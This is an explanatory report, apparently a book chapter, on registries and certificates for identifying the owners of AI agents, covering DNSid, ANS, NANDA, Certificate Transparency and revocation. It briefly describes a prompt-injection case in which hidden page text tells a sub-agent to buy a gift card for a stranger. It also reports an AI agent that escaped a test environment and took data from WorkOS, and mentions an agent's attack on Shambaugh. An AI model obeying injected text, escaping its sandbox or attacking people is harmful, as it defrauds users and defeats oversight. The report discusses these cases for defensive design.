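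The April version of Drake's draft sorts agents into five tiers. Agents tied to a computer's security chip rank highest, followed by those with a smart card or USB key. Secure areas inside processors and virtual chips on rented servers get a medium rating, partly because whoever controls the server software can create as many virtual chips as they like. An agent with only a software key can still register in the lowest tier and earn a reputation over time.

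Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". An identity and its reputation are permanent. The registry can only cancel an identity's link to a lost or compromised device, and nobody can revoke the identity itself. By May the draft had changed from a proposed IETF standard to an independent, experimental document. Drake works for 1id.com, which appears in the April draft as an example of an organisation that enrols agents.

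Tying an agent's identifier to a hardware chip would help a hotel refuse an agent that had failed to pay before, provided the agent came back with the same identity. But a chip can't pay for thirty rooms or obey a court order, and its maker may not know who bought it. USB security keys are also cheap enough that a scammer could afford a few dozen, so requiring hardware would slow someone who wanted a million identities far more than someone who needed twenty.

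The travel firm could still use Drake's system alongside a registry of responsible parties. Drake wants facts such as jurisdiction to be separate signed claims attached to an identity, and the name of a responsible party could be another such claim. A service that only wanted to limit fake accounts could accept the hardware identity alone, while a hotel selling rooms on credit could also require a registered owner.

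### When the checks pass and the name is wrong

A thief who copies the purchasing agent's secret key can sign orders that trace back to the travel firm. The $500 limit and Friday deadline cap the loss if the card company keeps a running total. A thief with the firm's own key could do far more, because that key can authorise new people and set new limits. The firm should keep it in secure hardware and use it rarely. OIDC-A also advises against shared secrets, which a thief could steal from either the agent or the service. After a theft, the firm has a reason to blame the thief for its own purchases. A registry could discourage this by recording when the firm reported the theft and holding the firm responsible for orders signed before the report, unless it could show that it hadn't made them.

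Front men are harder to catch because their documents are genuine. Suppose a scammer pays a student $200 to register an agent and hand over the key. The registry checks the student's passport properly, and every signature is valid. A victim who obtains the student's name may find someone who has no money and doesn't know who the scammer is. Banks face a similar problem with money mules, who let criminals use their accounts.

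Still, recruiting front men is harder than inventing names. Chan and colleagues point to a man whom US prosecutors accused in 2024 of obtaining millions of dollars by creating fake accounts to stream computer-generated music. If each account had needed a checked identity, he would have had to find willing people, any of whom might have reported him. A registry could limit how many agents one person may register, or ask who pays for the server. It could also require a deposit for risky uses, which would give victims some money even when the registered name was useless. But a deposit would shut out honest hobbyists who couldn't afford it, and asking about servers and payments would leave the registry holding more data that could leak.

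If someone registers with false documents, the owner record may name a person who doesn't exist or, worse, an innocent person whose papers were stolen. The victim of the theft needs a way to see and challenge the entry before a court treats it as proof. Registries that earn money from each registration may also be tempted to check too little. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

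Someone can also hijack an agent without stealing a key or lying to the registry. In a prompt injection attack, hidden text on a web page might instruct the printer sub-agent to buy a $180 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The sub-agent still has its own key. The order fails if Maya's permission covers only printers and the shop checks the item, but it may go through if she wrote "office purchases".

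*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises them to check who sent each request and what the person allowed, then apply their own limits. The shop might ask Maya to confirm any gift card purchase, even one her permission covers, and send her a receipt so that she can challenge it. Loosemore also wants such limits because some agents work inside a customer's browser and look exactly like the customer. If the gift card order still gets through, the shop can use the binding to trace it correctly to the travel firm, but the chain does not include the person who planted the hidden text.

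## The domain name system as a model for agent registries

The hotel can't check T-4821 until its software finds the record for that identifier. The domain name system (DNS) already does this kind of lookup for websites and email, turning a readable name into a server's network address. Several companies now want to extend it to agents.

### How DNS looks up a name

DNS is a hierarchy. The non-profit organisation ICANN coordinates the root, which is at the top and lists the endings that exist, such as .com and .org. A top-level registry runs each ending and keeps the master list of domains under it. Registrars sell those domains to the public and pay the registry a fee for each one. The customer who registers a domain is the registrant.

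Suppose the travel firm has registered travelfirm.example. (Engineers reserve the ending .example for illustrations, but it can stand in for a real one.) When a guest types the name into a browser, the lookup goes as follows:

1. The guest's computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. The guest's internet provider often runs it.
2. The resolver queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers for .example.
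3. The resolver queries one of those, which returns the addresses of the firm's own name servers.
4. One of the firm's name servers returns the website's address and a time limit, say 3,600 seconds.
5. The resolver passes the address to the guest and keeps a copy for an hour.

Keeping the copy is called caching. If 1,000 more guests use the same resolver within the hour, none of their lookups reaches the firm's servers. DNS handles about 500 trillion queries a day, and caches answer more than 90% of them, according to slides from an ITU (2026) workshop. But if the firm moves its website, some guests will get the old address for up to an hour.

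Ordinary DNS answers carry no signature, so someone who can interfere with the traffic could send guests to a fake site. DNSSEC, an optional extension, adds signatures at each level. The root signs a hash of the .example registry's public key, the registry signs a hash of the firm's public key, and the firm signs the website's address. The resolver already holds the root's public key, so it can check each signature in turn, and a forged address fails the last check. DNSSEC shows that the address came from whoever controls travelfirm.example, but it doesn't identify them.

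### What agent registries want to copy

All domain names share one root, so two registrants can't hold travelfirm.example at the same time. If competing agent registries each assigned their own numbers, T-4821 could be a booking agent in one and a spam bot in another. A domain name would give an agent an identifier that is unique everywhere.

DNS also delegates administration. Once the firm has its domain, it can create names such as bookings.travelfirm.example on its own servers without asking the registry or paying more. An agent registry could likewise let firms create identifiers for the agents they run, which would help if there were millions of agents.

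Registrars compete, and a registrant can usually move a domain to another registrar and keep the name. Under the same rule, the travel firm could keep T-4821 if it changed registrars over a price rise. But competition may favour the registrars that check their customers' identities least, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on knowing who those customers are.

Finally, lookup takes few resources, and the hotel could do it without a contract or new equipment. Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, whom the Linux Foundation quotes in support of a related project, points out that DNS is fast, works at global scale and is familiar to every network.

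### How DNSid would work

DNSid would use DNS to record who is responsible for an agent. Ihsanullah (2026), in *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)*, gives each agent a domain name and adds a short text record, which anyone can look up by putting "_dnsid." in front of the name. If T-4821 had the name t-4821.travelfirm.example, its record would contain these main parts:

| Tag | Content for T-4821 |
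|---|---|
| gi | The responsible party's domain, travelfirm.example |
| ek | Where to find the firm's public key |
| ku | Where to find the agent's public key |
| su | Where to check whether the registration is active |
| lr | Where to find the agent's history in a ledger |
| sg | The firm's signature over the rest of the record |

The firm must sign the record with one key, and the agent must sign messages such as bookings with another. A thief who copies the agent's key can impersonate the agent but can't rewrite the record to name another owner, and the firm can still revoke the identity.

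The ledger is a transparency log, a list that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Its first entry for T-4821 contains both public keys and needs both signatures. A stranger therefore can't register an agent in the firm's name, and the firm can't claim an agent whose key it doesn't have. Later entries record new keys, revocation or planned retirement. If the hotel complains a year later, it can work out which key was valid on the day of the booking, even if the agent is gone.

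Before accepting a booking, the hotel's software would fetch the record and check the firm's signature. It would then connect securely to the agent, compare the keys with the ledger and confirm that the registration was active. If the status page was down, the result would be "indeterminate", and the hotel could decide whether to take the risk.

The ledger check isn't ready for general use because the draft lists the properties a ledger must have but doesn't define its format. For now, the firm and the hotel would have to agree on one privately. Allie Kline, then interim chief executive of the group behind DNSid, said in Agentic Web News' *Who owns that AI agent?* (2026) that the group had first leaned towards a blockchain but would now accept other kinds of append-only log.

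DNSid also gives the firm a lot of control over its own record. The firm chooses the ledger and declares whether the agent is active, and only the firm's key can sign a revocation. If the firm refuses to revoke T-4821 after thirty unpaid bookings, the hotel can't. A registrar could suspend travelfirm.example, but that would take down the firm's website and email too.

When a platform hosts agents for its users, DNSid treats the platform as the responsible party and leaves it to keep track of which user did what.

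### Innovation Labs and Known

DNSid came from Innovation Labs, which the domain company Identity Digital set up as a division in April 2026. Innovation Labs became a separate company called Known on 22 September. According to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*, Identity Digital is still a strategic investor and founding partner.

Vint Cerf stayed on the advisory council after the split. Domain Name Wire (2026) notes that he helped to establish ICANN, so he knows how DNS is governed as well as how it works. But he is an adviser, and the draft names only Ihsanullah as its author. Enterprise AI World's *Innovation Labs by Identity Digital Announce Initiative to Help Shape Accountability Framework* lists Teresa Shea, a former director of signals intelligence at the US National Security Agency, among the council's first members. Known added a former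 CIA officer in December. Their backgrounds may worry people who fear surveillance, but the design doesn't require Known to hold the owners' names, which registrars would have.

DNSid is much more developed as a proposal than as a working system. On 2 December it was still one person's draft, which the IETF had not adopted and would expire at the end of the month. In June, Kline described the groups that Innovation Labs hoped would adopt DNSid, including large technology companies, banks and healthcare firms.

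It also has rivals. In September, the German newsletter Domain Brief counted about half a dozen proposals for putting agents into DNS (*Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*). Some are for finding agents and others for identifying their owners. In July, the IETF held a special session on finding agents, but it had not yet formed a working group.

### Agents that arrive as visitors

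A guest types in a domain name to reach a hotel's server. When a booking agent reaches that server, the hotel has the reverse problem of finding out where the agent came from. Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe agents as "a new kind of visitor to the web" in *Building an open Agentic Internet*.

DNS works well for agents that wait for others to contact them. *DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID)* (2026), for example, would help software find the agents that an organisation offers. When an agent contacts a service, the service can use a reverse DNS lookup to turn the agent's network address into a name. But the internet provider or hosting company usually chooses that name, so it seldom identifies the agent's operator.

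A visiting agent therefore has to give its name and prove that the name belongs to it. *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Jeftovic, 2026) proposes Groundmark, a system in which the agent signs each web request and says where in DNS to find its public key. The hotel looks up the key and checks the signature. Groundmark requires DNSSEC, while DNSid only recommends it. DNSid's agent key could sign requests too, but Ihsanullah leaves the details of that exchange to other standards.

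CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes a case in which a name would have been useful. On 30 October, an intruder copied many records from a sales tool at WorkOS, which makes login software. WorkOS could not find out who was responsible. A security researcher then read the company's public notice and admitted that the intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment. DNS could have led WorkOS to the researcher only if the agent's requests had carried a signed name. Software around an agent can add one automatically, but an agent that escapes its test environment may leave that software behind.

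### Short-lived agents and the NANDA index

DNS is efficient partly because many people look up the same names, so resolvers can reuse cached records. If each of the travel firm's 200 sub-agents had its own name and contacted one hotel, the hotel's resolver would have to fetch 200 new records and would probably never reuse them. The sample record in Ihsanullah's draft can be cached for 300 seconds, so the record of an agent that ran for ten seconds could stay in the cache for almost five minutes after the agent finished. Resolvers also cache the answer that a name doesn't exist. If someone looks up a sub-agent just before the firm publishes its record, the sub-agent may finish its work before that answer expires.

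*Beyond DNS* (2025), by Ramesh Raskar and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, makes a broader version of this argument. They expect billions or even trillions of agents that negotiate, delegate and move between machines in milliseconds, and they argue that DNS would struggle to keep up. They propose the NANDA index, which would hold only a small record for each agent. The record would point to a signed document called AgentFacts, which describes the agent's abilities, credentials and network addresses. When an agent moves, its operator can update AgentFacts without changing the index. They aim to make revocation take effect in less than a second. The index would also cover agents listed in other registries.

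NANDA and DNSid both keep a small, stable record and put the details elsewhere. Despite the title of the NANDA paper, *Beyond DNS*, NANDA would still use ordinary web addresses, which depend on DNS. The two systems differ mainly in purpose. NANDA is meant to help agents find each other and check each other's abilities, while DNSid is meant to keep a lasting record of who is responsible.

Speed matters a lot for finding an agent that keeps moving, but less for recourse. T-4821 identifies a deployment, so it can stay the same however often the agent moves, and the 200 sub-agents don't need their own DNS records. Revocation does need to be fast, because a thief with a stolen key can do a lot of damage in five minutes. DNSid therefore makes the hotel check the status page directly, which gives up some of the savings from caching.

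### False names and resold domains

Registrars of common endings such as .com generally have to confirm that a customer's email address or phone number works, but they don't have to verify the customer's identity. A scammer can register a domain under a stolen name and publish a valid DNSid record. Ihsanullah leaves it to outside checks to establish whether the responsible party is legitimate.

A domain can also change hands. Suppose the travel firm lets travelfirm.example lapse in June and a stranger buys it. The stranger controls the website and can publish new DNSid records. A hotel with a complaint about a May booking could use the ledger to find the key that was valid in May and the domain it was tied to. But the entry doesn't include the firm's legal name, so the hotel would still need the registrar's old customer record.

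The stranger couldn't take over T-4821's good reputation so easily, because Ihsanullah's draft has no way to transfer responsibility to a new owner while keeping the agent's history. Both the stranger and an honest buyer of the whole business would have to start a new identity, at least until a later version adds a procedure for sales.

### What the domain companies would earn

Identity Digital, which launched DNSid, earns money when people register names under its top-level domains. At the launch, it called itself the operator of the world's largest portfolio of these domains (Identity Digital, 2026), and in October it announced that it had applied for 216 more. Domain Name Wire, which covers the industry, observed in May that agent identity could help the domain business grow. The registrar GoDaddy shares this interest. Jared Sine, a GoDaddy executive, argued for a DNS-based solution in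 *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (2026), and the company has contributed to a competing design, the Agent Name Service.

The interest matters for one piece of advice in the draft, though it doesn't make the designs bad, and DNSid would work with domains from any registry. Ihsanullah allows a firm to put all its agents under a domain it already owns, which adds no registration fees, but says that accountability and privacy are strongest when each agent has its own domain. At $10 a domain, a firm with 1,000 agents would pay $10,000 a year.

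The privacy argument for separate domains is sound. Anyone who looks up t-4821.travelfirm.example can see that it belongs to the travel firm. If the firm registered a meaningless domain and also used it in the gi tag, the hotel would see only that domain, and the link to the firm would be in the registrar's customer file. The accountability argument is weaker because the same firm is responsible either way. A firm that doesn't mind being recognised could reasonably keep all its agents under one domain.

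## Certificate authorities as a model for trust in agents

The hotel gets T-4821's public key from DNSid, but a separate party has to check that the travel firm is legitimate. Websites have relied on outside checkers, called certificate authorities, since the 1990s, and several designs for agents reuse their methods.

### How a browser checks a website

When a guest opens travelfirm.example, the site's server sends the browser two certificates. The leaf certificate contains the site's name, its public key and the certificate's start and expiry dates. The intermediate certificate contains the public key that the browser uses to check the signature on the leaf. A third certificate, the root, contains the key for checking the signature on the intermediate. The root is already on the guest's computer, along with more than a hundred others that the browser's maker has accepted.

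The browser then checks that:

1. The name in the leaf matches the address the guest typed.
2. Today's date falls within the validity period of each certificate.
3. The signature on the leaf matches the intermediate's public key.
4. The signature on the intermediate matches the root's public key, and the root is on the trusted list.
5. As far as the browser can tell, the authority hasn't revoked either certificate.
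6. The server can sign part of the opening exchange with the leaf's secret key, so it isn't just showing a copied certificate.

An intermediate certificate lets a certificate authority keep its root certificate's secret key offline and use it rarely. If someone steals the intermediate's key, the authority can revoke the intermediate certificate without replacing the root on billions of devices.

A large weakness of the system is that almost any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any name. The guest's browser would accept a certificate for travelfirm.example from a company the travel firm has never heard of.

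### The same check under the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies this method to agents. According to It's FOSS, GoDaddy built a version on the service that handles its 100 million or more active website certificates, and was running it months before ANS came under neutral governance. ANS became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026, with eleven supporting organisations and a specification in seven documents. The foundation called the specification "formalized", but the project's own site, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development.

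*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the procedure in detail. Suppose the travel firm wants to register version 1.0.0 of its booking agent at t-4821.travelfirm.example. The registry gives the firm a random value to publish in DNS or on its website, then checks that the value is there. This confirms that the firm controls the domain. An ordinary web authority then issues a certificate for the domain name, and a private authority issues an identity certificate for the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.t-4821.travelfirm.example. Finally, the registry enters the registration in a public log and can't remove it afterwards.

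When the agent contacts the hotel, the agent is the visitor, so it has to show its certificate.

| Check | Guest's browser and a website | Hotel and a visiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Already on the browser's list | The private authority's root, which the hotel must install |
| Leaf | Certificate for travelfirm.example | Identity certificate for the agent's domain and version |
| Possession | The server signs part of the opening exchange | The agent does the same |
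| Expiry | Web rules set the longest lifetime | The private authority chooses the lifetime |
| Revocation | A list or a query to the authority | The same, plus the agent's status in the log |

The hotel must install the root itself because web rules prevent public authorities from putting an ans:// name in a certificate. An intermediate may sit between the root and the leaf, as on the web. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the system, gives a short algorithm for following such a chain. At each certificate, the software finds the authority that signed it, rejects the certificate if that authority has revoked it, and continues upwards until it reaches an authority it trusts. The algorithm does not check the expiry date, which a working system would also have to do.

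Some of this has changed since April. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report, describes the identity certificate as optional in the newer specification. The hotel would still check that the agent's certificate is in the log, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the secret key. The newer version also leaves out delegation, so Maya's $500 limit for the printer would need a separate signed permission.

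### Control of a name

A certificate can support three claims about its holder, namely that the holder controls a name, is a certain legal person, or behaves well. On the web, certificates have succeeded mainly at proving control of a name. Software can check this in seconds, and the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt has done so for free since 2015. According to its figures from Firefox, the encrypted share of page loads rose from about 40% in late 2015 to about 80% five years later.

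Criminals can get these certificates too. The security company PhishLabs found that 84% of phishing sites used encryption in the last quarter of 2020. Their certificates were accurate, since the criminals did control the domains.

Courtney and colleagues use a similar problem to explain why agents need ANS. A company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but an attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. ANS in its basic form doesn't solve this, because the minimum registration requires only a domain, a version number, an endpoint (the address where the agent can be reached) and a key, all of which the attacker can supply. The payment agent is safe only if it already knows the supplier's real domain or requires proof of the supplier's legal identity.

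The version number has a similar limit. Every change to an agent's software is supposed to get a new version and a new identity certificate, so that a supplier can't pass a security audit and then quietly replace the model. But the registry records the version the operator declares and can't check it against the software. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running program to future work.

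### Legal identity

For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the authority also confirms that the applicant is a real, registered company. Chrome used to display the company's name beside the web address. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google removed the name for some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. Most measures of behaviour didn't change. In September 2019, Chrome moved the name into a menu that few people open.

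Legal names can also mislead people who do read them. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll spent $177 to set up a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtain an EV certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is a different business, registered in Delaware.

The Chrome experiment is weak evidence against legal identity checks for agents. It showed that people ignored a name on a screen, but a hotel's software can refuse any agent whose owner hasn't been checked. The name also only has to be on file when the hotel goes to court, so recourse doesn't depend on anyone noticing it during booking. Carroll's experiment is more relevant, because a payment agent that compared only company names would have accepted his certificate. A payment agent should compare a company number and jurisdiction, or an LEI.

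Legal identity has become a smaller part of ANS. In the 2025 paper, the registry was to validate the legal entity asking for registration. By April 2026, control of a domain was enough to register, and the LEI was an optional field. According to Le Fil IA, the newer specification postpones the part that covers LEIs. The hotel could therefore complete the ANS check correctly and still not know whom to sue. If the domain's registrar never verified its customer, it might be that nobody else in the system knows either.

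### Good conduct

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had TRUSTe's privacy seal with other popular sites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested about half a million sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

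Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites are keener to apply for a seal, because they gain more from it than already trusted sites do, and that TRUSTe turned too few of them away. The seal itself didn't necessarily make sites worse. Sites certified by a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, were somewhat more trustworthy than average. In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

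A seal of good conduct for agents could have the same weakness, and it could be out of date within a day if the agent got a new prompt or model. Courtney and colleagues sensibly keep conduct out of the identity certificate. Outside auditors would vouch for an operator's security practices, and competing scoring services would track payments and disputes. Their names for levels of checking are less well chosen. "Gold" means the hotel checked the certificate, a matching DNS record and the log. A scammer's agent can pass all three checks, and a hotel manager could easily mistake "gold" for a recommendation.

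### DigiNotar

Even a claim about control of a name is only as reliable as the authority that makes it. Many Dutch government websites used certificates from DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority. The security company Fox-IT investigated a break-in at DigiNotar and published its first findings in September 2011. An intruder had entered DigiNotar's network by 17 June and on 10 July created a certificate, which Google had never requested, for every address ending in google.com.

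Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. In July, DigiNotar noticed the break-in and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public. From 4 August, somebody used that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google. Browsers that received the certificate often queried DigiNotar's server to check whether it was still valid, and the server's records contained about 300,000 different internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever controlled those connections could have read people's email.

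The fraud was discovered in late August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because the false certificate's key wasn't on the browser's built-in list of keys for Google's sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

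Fox-IT found that the intruder had tampered with log files, so DigiNotar could not be sure it had found every false certificate. An authority can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know about. Google had no way to see which certificates other companies had issued in its name.

### Transparency logs

Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as a specification in 2013. Authorities send new certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, normally within a day. Chrome has required such promises for all new certificates since 2018. A false certificate for google.com would now either fail in Chrome or appear in a log where Google could find it.

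The hotel can check that a log contains a particular entry without downloading the whole log. Logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single number, the root hash, is left. (The root hash is unrelated to a root certificate.) In this example, a log has eight entries and T-4821's registration is the sixth. Real logs use 256-bit hashes, but the example uses two-digit numbers. It combines each pair by multiplying the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

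| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 8 | 16, 45, 7, 88, 31, **60**, 19, 74 |
| Pairs | 63, 37, 13, 75 |
| Groups of four | 48, 64 |
| Root hash | 92 |

The log operator signs and publishes the root hash, 92. The hotel has T-4821's registration, so it can work out the entry's hash, 60. The log supplies three more numbers: 31, 75 and 48. The hotel then calculates:

1. 3 × 31 + 7 × 60 = 513, which gives 13.
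2. 3 × 13 + 7 × 75 = 564, which gives 64.
3. 3 × 48 + 7 × 64 = 592, which gives 92.

The result matches the signed root hash, so the registration is in the log. If someone had changed the registration and its hash had become 61, the same steps would have given 20, 85 and finally 39. With two-digit hashes, anyone could find a different entry that matches the root hash, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with real hashes.

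Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight entries because 2³ = 8, and a million entries need 20 because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof with 20 hashes takes up 640 bytes. A log of a billion agents would need about 30 hashes per proof, which is still less than a kilobyte.

A similar calculation, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log in the same order. The operator therefore can't quietly delete a registration after a complaint. But it could keep two versions of the log, showing the hotel a version that includes a false agent and the travel firm a version that doesn't. Each version would pass its own checks, so the hotel and the travel firm would notice only if they compared root hashes. In ANS, the same company may run both the registry and the log, so Courtney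 and colleagues propose publishing root hashes on a ledger that neither the registry operator nor the log operator controls.

A log also doesn't prevent false entries, so somebody has to look for them. In 2015, Google noticed in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission, and further searches turned up many more improper test certificates. Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare didn't find out until September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. A travel firm or a hobbyist is less likely than Cloudflare to watch a log of agents, so a registry should probably alert owners automatically when a new entry uses their name.

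### What a public log of agents would reveal

Public logs of website certificates already disclose more than many companies would like. Attackers search them for names such as "vpn" or "staging", which may lead to poorly protected systems. A company can hide individual names with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under a domain such as travelfirm.example. ANS can't easily offer this, because each entry has to identify one agent and one version.

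Courtney and colleagues include a sample log entry for an invented customer support agent. It contains the agent's domain, display name and version, the hashes of its certificates, its DNS records, and its registration and expiry dates. It also contains the owner's LEI, which can be used to look up the owner's legal name. Leaving out the LEI would not be enough to make the owner anonymous.

The entry also has a ProviderID, a number that the registry gives to whoever controls the domain. Suppose the travel firm buys two domains with meaningless names so that nobody can connect its booking agent with its refund agent. If both entries contain PID-8294, anyone can see that the agents have the same owner. Once one agent names the firm in a message, anyone who reads the message can work out who owns the other agent too.

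Because every software change gets a new dated entry, a competitor could also see when the firm launched an agent, how often it fixed problems and when it abandoned the agent. The log is public and needs no login, so the competitor could collect all of this automatically. The firm could not remove the entries later. A hobbyist whose domain contains their own name would have a permanent public record of every agent they ran there, including any they registered when young and later regretted.

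Lookups can also reveal information, because if the hotel queries the log each time T-4821 makes a booking, the log's operator learns that the two are doing business. ANS can avoid this by letting the agent present its own receipt, which contains the signed root hash and the proof, so the hotel can do the calculation without contacting the log. The April draft covers this case and the visibility of agents' names in network traffic, but not what the entries themselves disclose.

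### Why revocation works poorly on the web

An authority can revoke a website's certificate in minutes, but browsers may not receive the update until much later. The older way to notify them is a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. These lists can be long, and a browser may have an old copy. With the newer method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queries the authority about one certificate while the page loads. This takes time and reveals to the authority which site the user is visiting.

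If the authority's server didn't answer when a browser asked whether a certificate had been revoked, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, since otherwise one broken server could have made thousands of websites unreachable. In 2012, Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this kind of check to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, because an attacker who can redirect a user to a fake site can usually block the query as well.

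Certificate owners are also slow to ask for revocation. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that could leak secret keys from web servers. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues found that the owners of 87% of the vulnerable certificates in their study hadn't revoked them three weeks later. Chrome had largely replaced live revocation queries with a short list of revoked certificates that Google sends to every copy of the browser. In 2015, Liu, Tome and colleagues calculated that this list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

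Some of this has improved. Firefox now downloads a compressed record of revoked certificates several times a day and can check a certificate against it without contacting anyone. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons.

ANS partly repeats the old mistake. Under the April draft, an agent that can't reach the log falls back on the certificate and DNS checks and records that it did so, so an attacker who can block access to the log can force the weaker check. The ANS software library described in Docs.rs' *ans-verify 0.1.3* handles one case better. The other side presents a status token, which is a signed, expiring statement that its registration is active. If the token is missing or expired, the library by default looks up the agent's log entry instead of accepting the certificate alone.

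### Shorter lifetimes

Revocation matters less when certificates expire quickly. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of these certificates in stages, with no votes against.

| Certificates issued | Longest lifetime | How long an authority may rely on one check of the domain |
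|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, the certificate will remain valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 100 days under the current limit and about 24 days under the limit for 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, which would reduce that average to about three days. Software has to renew such certificates automatically, and if an authority were offline for a week, many websites could go down.

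These limits don't apply to the identity certificates in ANS. The registration in the sample log entry lasts seven months, from 5 March to 5 October. A registry could choose six days instead. Agents may suit such short terms because they run on software that can renew a certificate without human help.

### Stopping a harmful agent

Suppose a thief copies T-4821's secret key and makes a false booking every ten seconds. Courtney and colleagues want revocations to appear in the private authority's records within five minutes, by which time the thief could have made 30 bookings. According to Le Fil IA, the newer specification allows up to 2 hours and 10 minutes when the hotel checks offline, enough time for 780 bookings. Both delays start when the registry revokes the agent, so the time the travel firm takes to notice the theft is additional.

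A hotel could accept a recent status token for a single refundable room and require a live status check for anything expensive. If the live check gets no answer, the hotel should refuse the agent, although browser makers were unwilling to block connections in the same situation. Legitimate bookings would then be delayed whenever the status service was down. The April draft sets a target of 99.9% uptime for the registry, and a status service that only just met the same target would be down for almost nine hours a year. A hotel could probably tolerate a few delayed bookings, but a hospital ordering medicine would need another way to confirm the order.

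Short certificate lifetimes help much less when the registered owner runs the harmful agent. A scammer who still controls the domain will pass the next check, and software will renew the certificate unless somebody refuses because of the agent's conduct. Under the April draft, the registry revokes an agent when its operator retires it, when the domain changes hands or when the operator keeps failing the domain check. The draft has no procedure for handling a complaint from a hotel left with thirty unpaid rooms. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a later paper on governance.

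Revoking an agent's certificate also leaves the agent running. Services that check certificates will turn it away, but it can still send email, publish essays and use any site that doesn't check them. MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account and a web page for its attack on Shambaugh. Revoking a certificate would have stopped it only if GitHub had required one. Otherwise, someone would have had to close the account or switch off the machine.

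## Public registration proofs and private owner records

The owner of a harmful agent is usually the person who can most easily switch it off, and the registry records who the owner is. Chan and colleagues suggest that people without authorisation might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A registry can limit disclosure in this way by splitting each entry into a private owner record and a public registration proof, which lets anyone check that T-4821 is genuine and current.

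### One entry in two layers

T-4821's entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | T-4821 | Anyone |
| Status | Active since 12 January 2026 | Anyone |
| Issuing registry | Registry 12 | Anyone |
| Expiry | 12 January 2027 | Anyone |
| Public key | A long number | Anyone |
| Model | Version and date of last change | Anyone |
| Contact relay | A web form that forwards messages to the owner | Anyone |
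| Legal name | Example Travel Ltd | Registry |
| Address for legal papers | 14 Harbour Street | Registry |
| Direct contact | A manager's email and phone number | Registry |
| Identity evidence | Company register extract, checked 12 January 2026 | Registry |
| Earlier owners | None | Registry |
| Past requests | Who asked for this record, why, and the answer | Registry |

The contact relay may settle many disputes without revealing the owner's name. If MJ Rathbun had been registered, a relay could have delivered Shambaugh's appeal to its operator on the first day. Domain names already have relays. Under ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026), a registrar that hides an owner's email address must publish a form or a substitute address that doesn't identify them. The registrar must log that it forwarded each message, but the log must not include the sender, the recipient or the contents.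 An owner can still ignore the message. A registry could suspend agents whose owners don't answer serious complaints, but it would then need to filter out complaints from competitors who only want the agent suspended.

If the registry records which identity document it checked and when, it may not need to keep a scan of anyone's passport. A break-in would then expose less personal data.

Even harmless-looking public fields can help identify an owner. A registry might publish the owner's country, as ICANN's policy requires for domains, so that a harmed person knows roughly where to sue. Suppose 100 people in Malta have registered agents over the past two years. If each entry also gives the exact registration date, there is only about one candidate per week, and a social media post about somebody's new agent could identify them. For individual owners, the registry could publish only the year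 and answer yes or no when someone asks whether the agent was registered on a particular day. A transparency log that dates every entry would still reveal the exact date.

### Three queries

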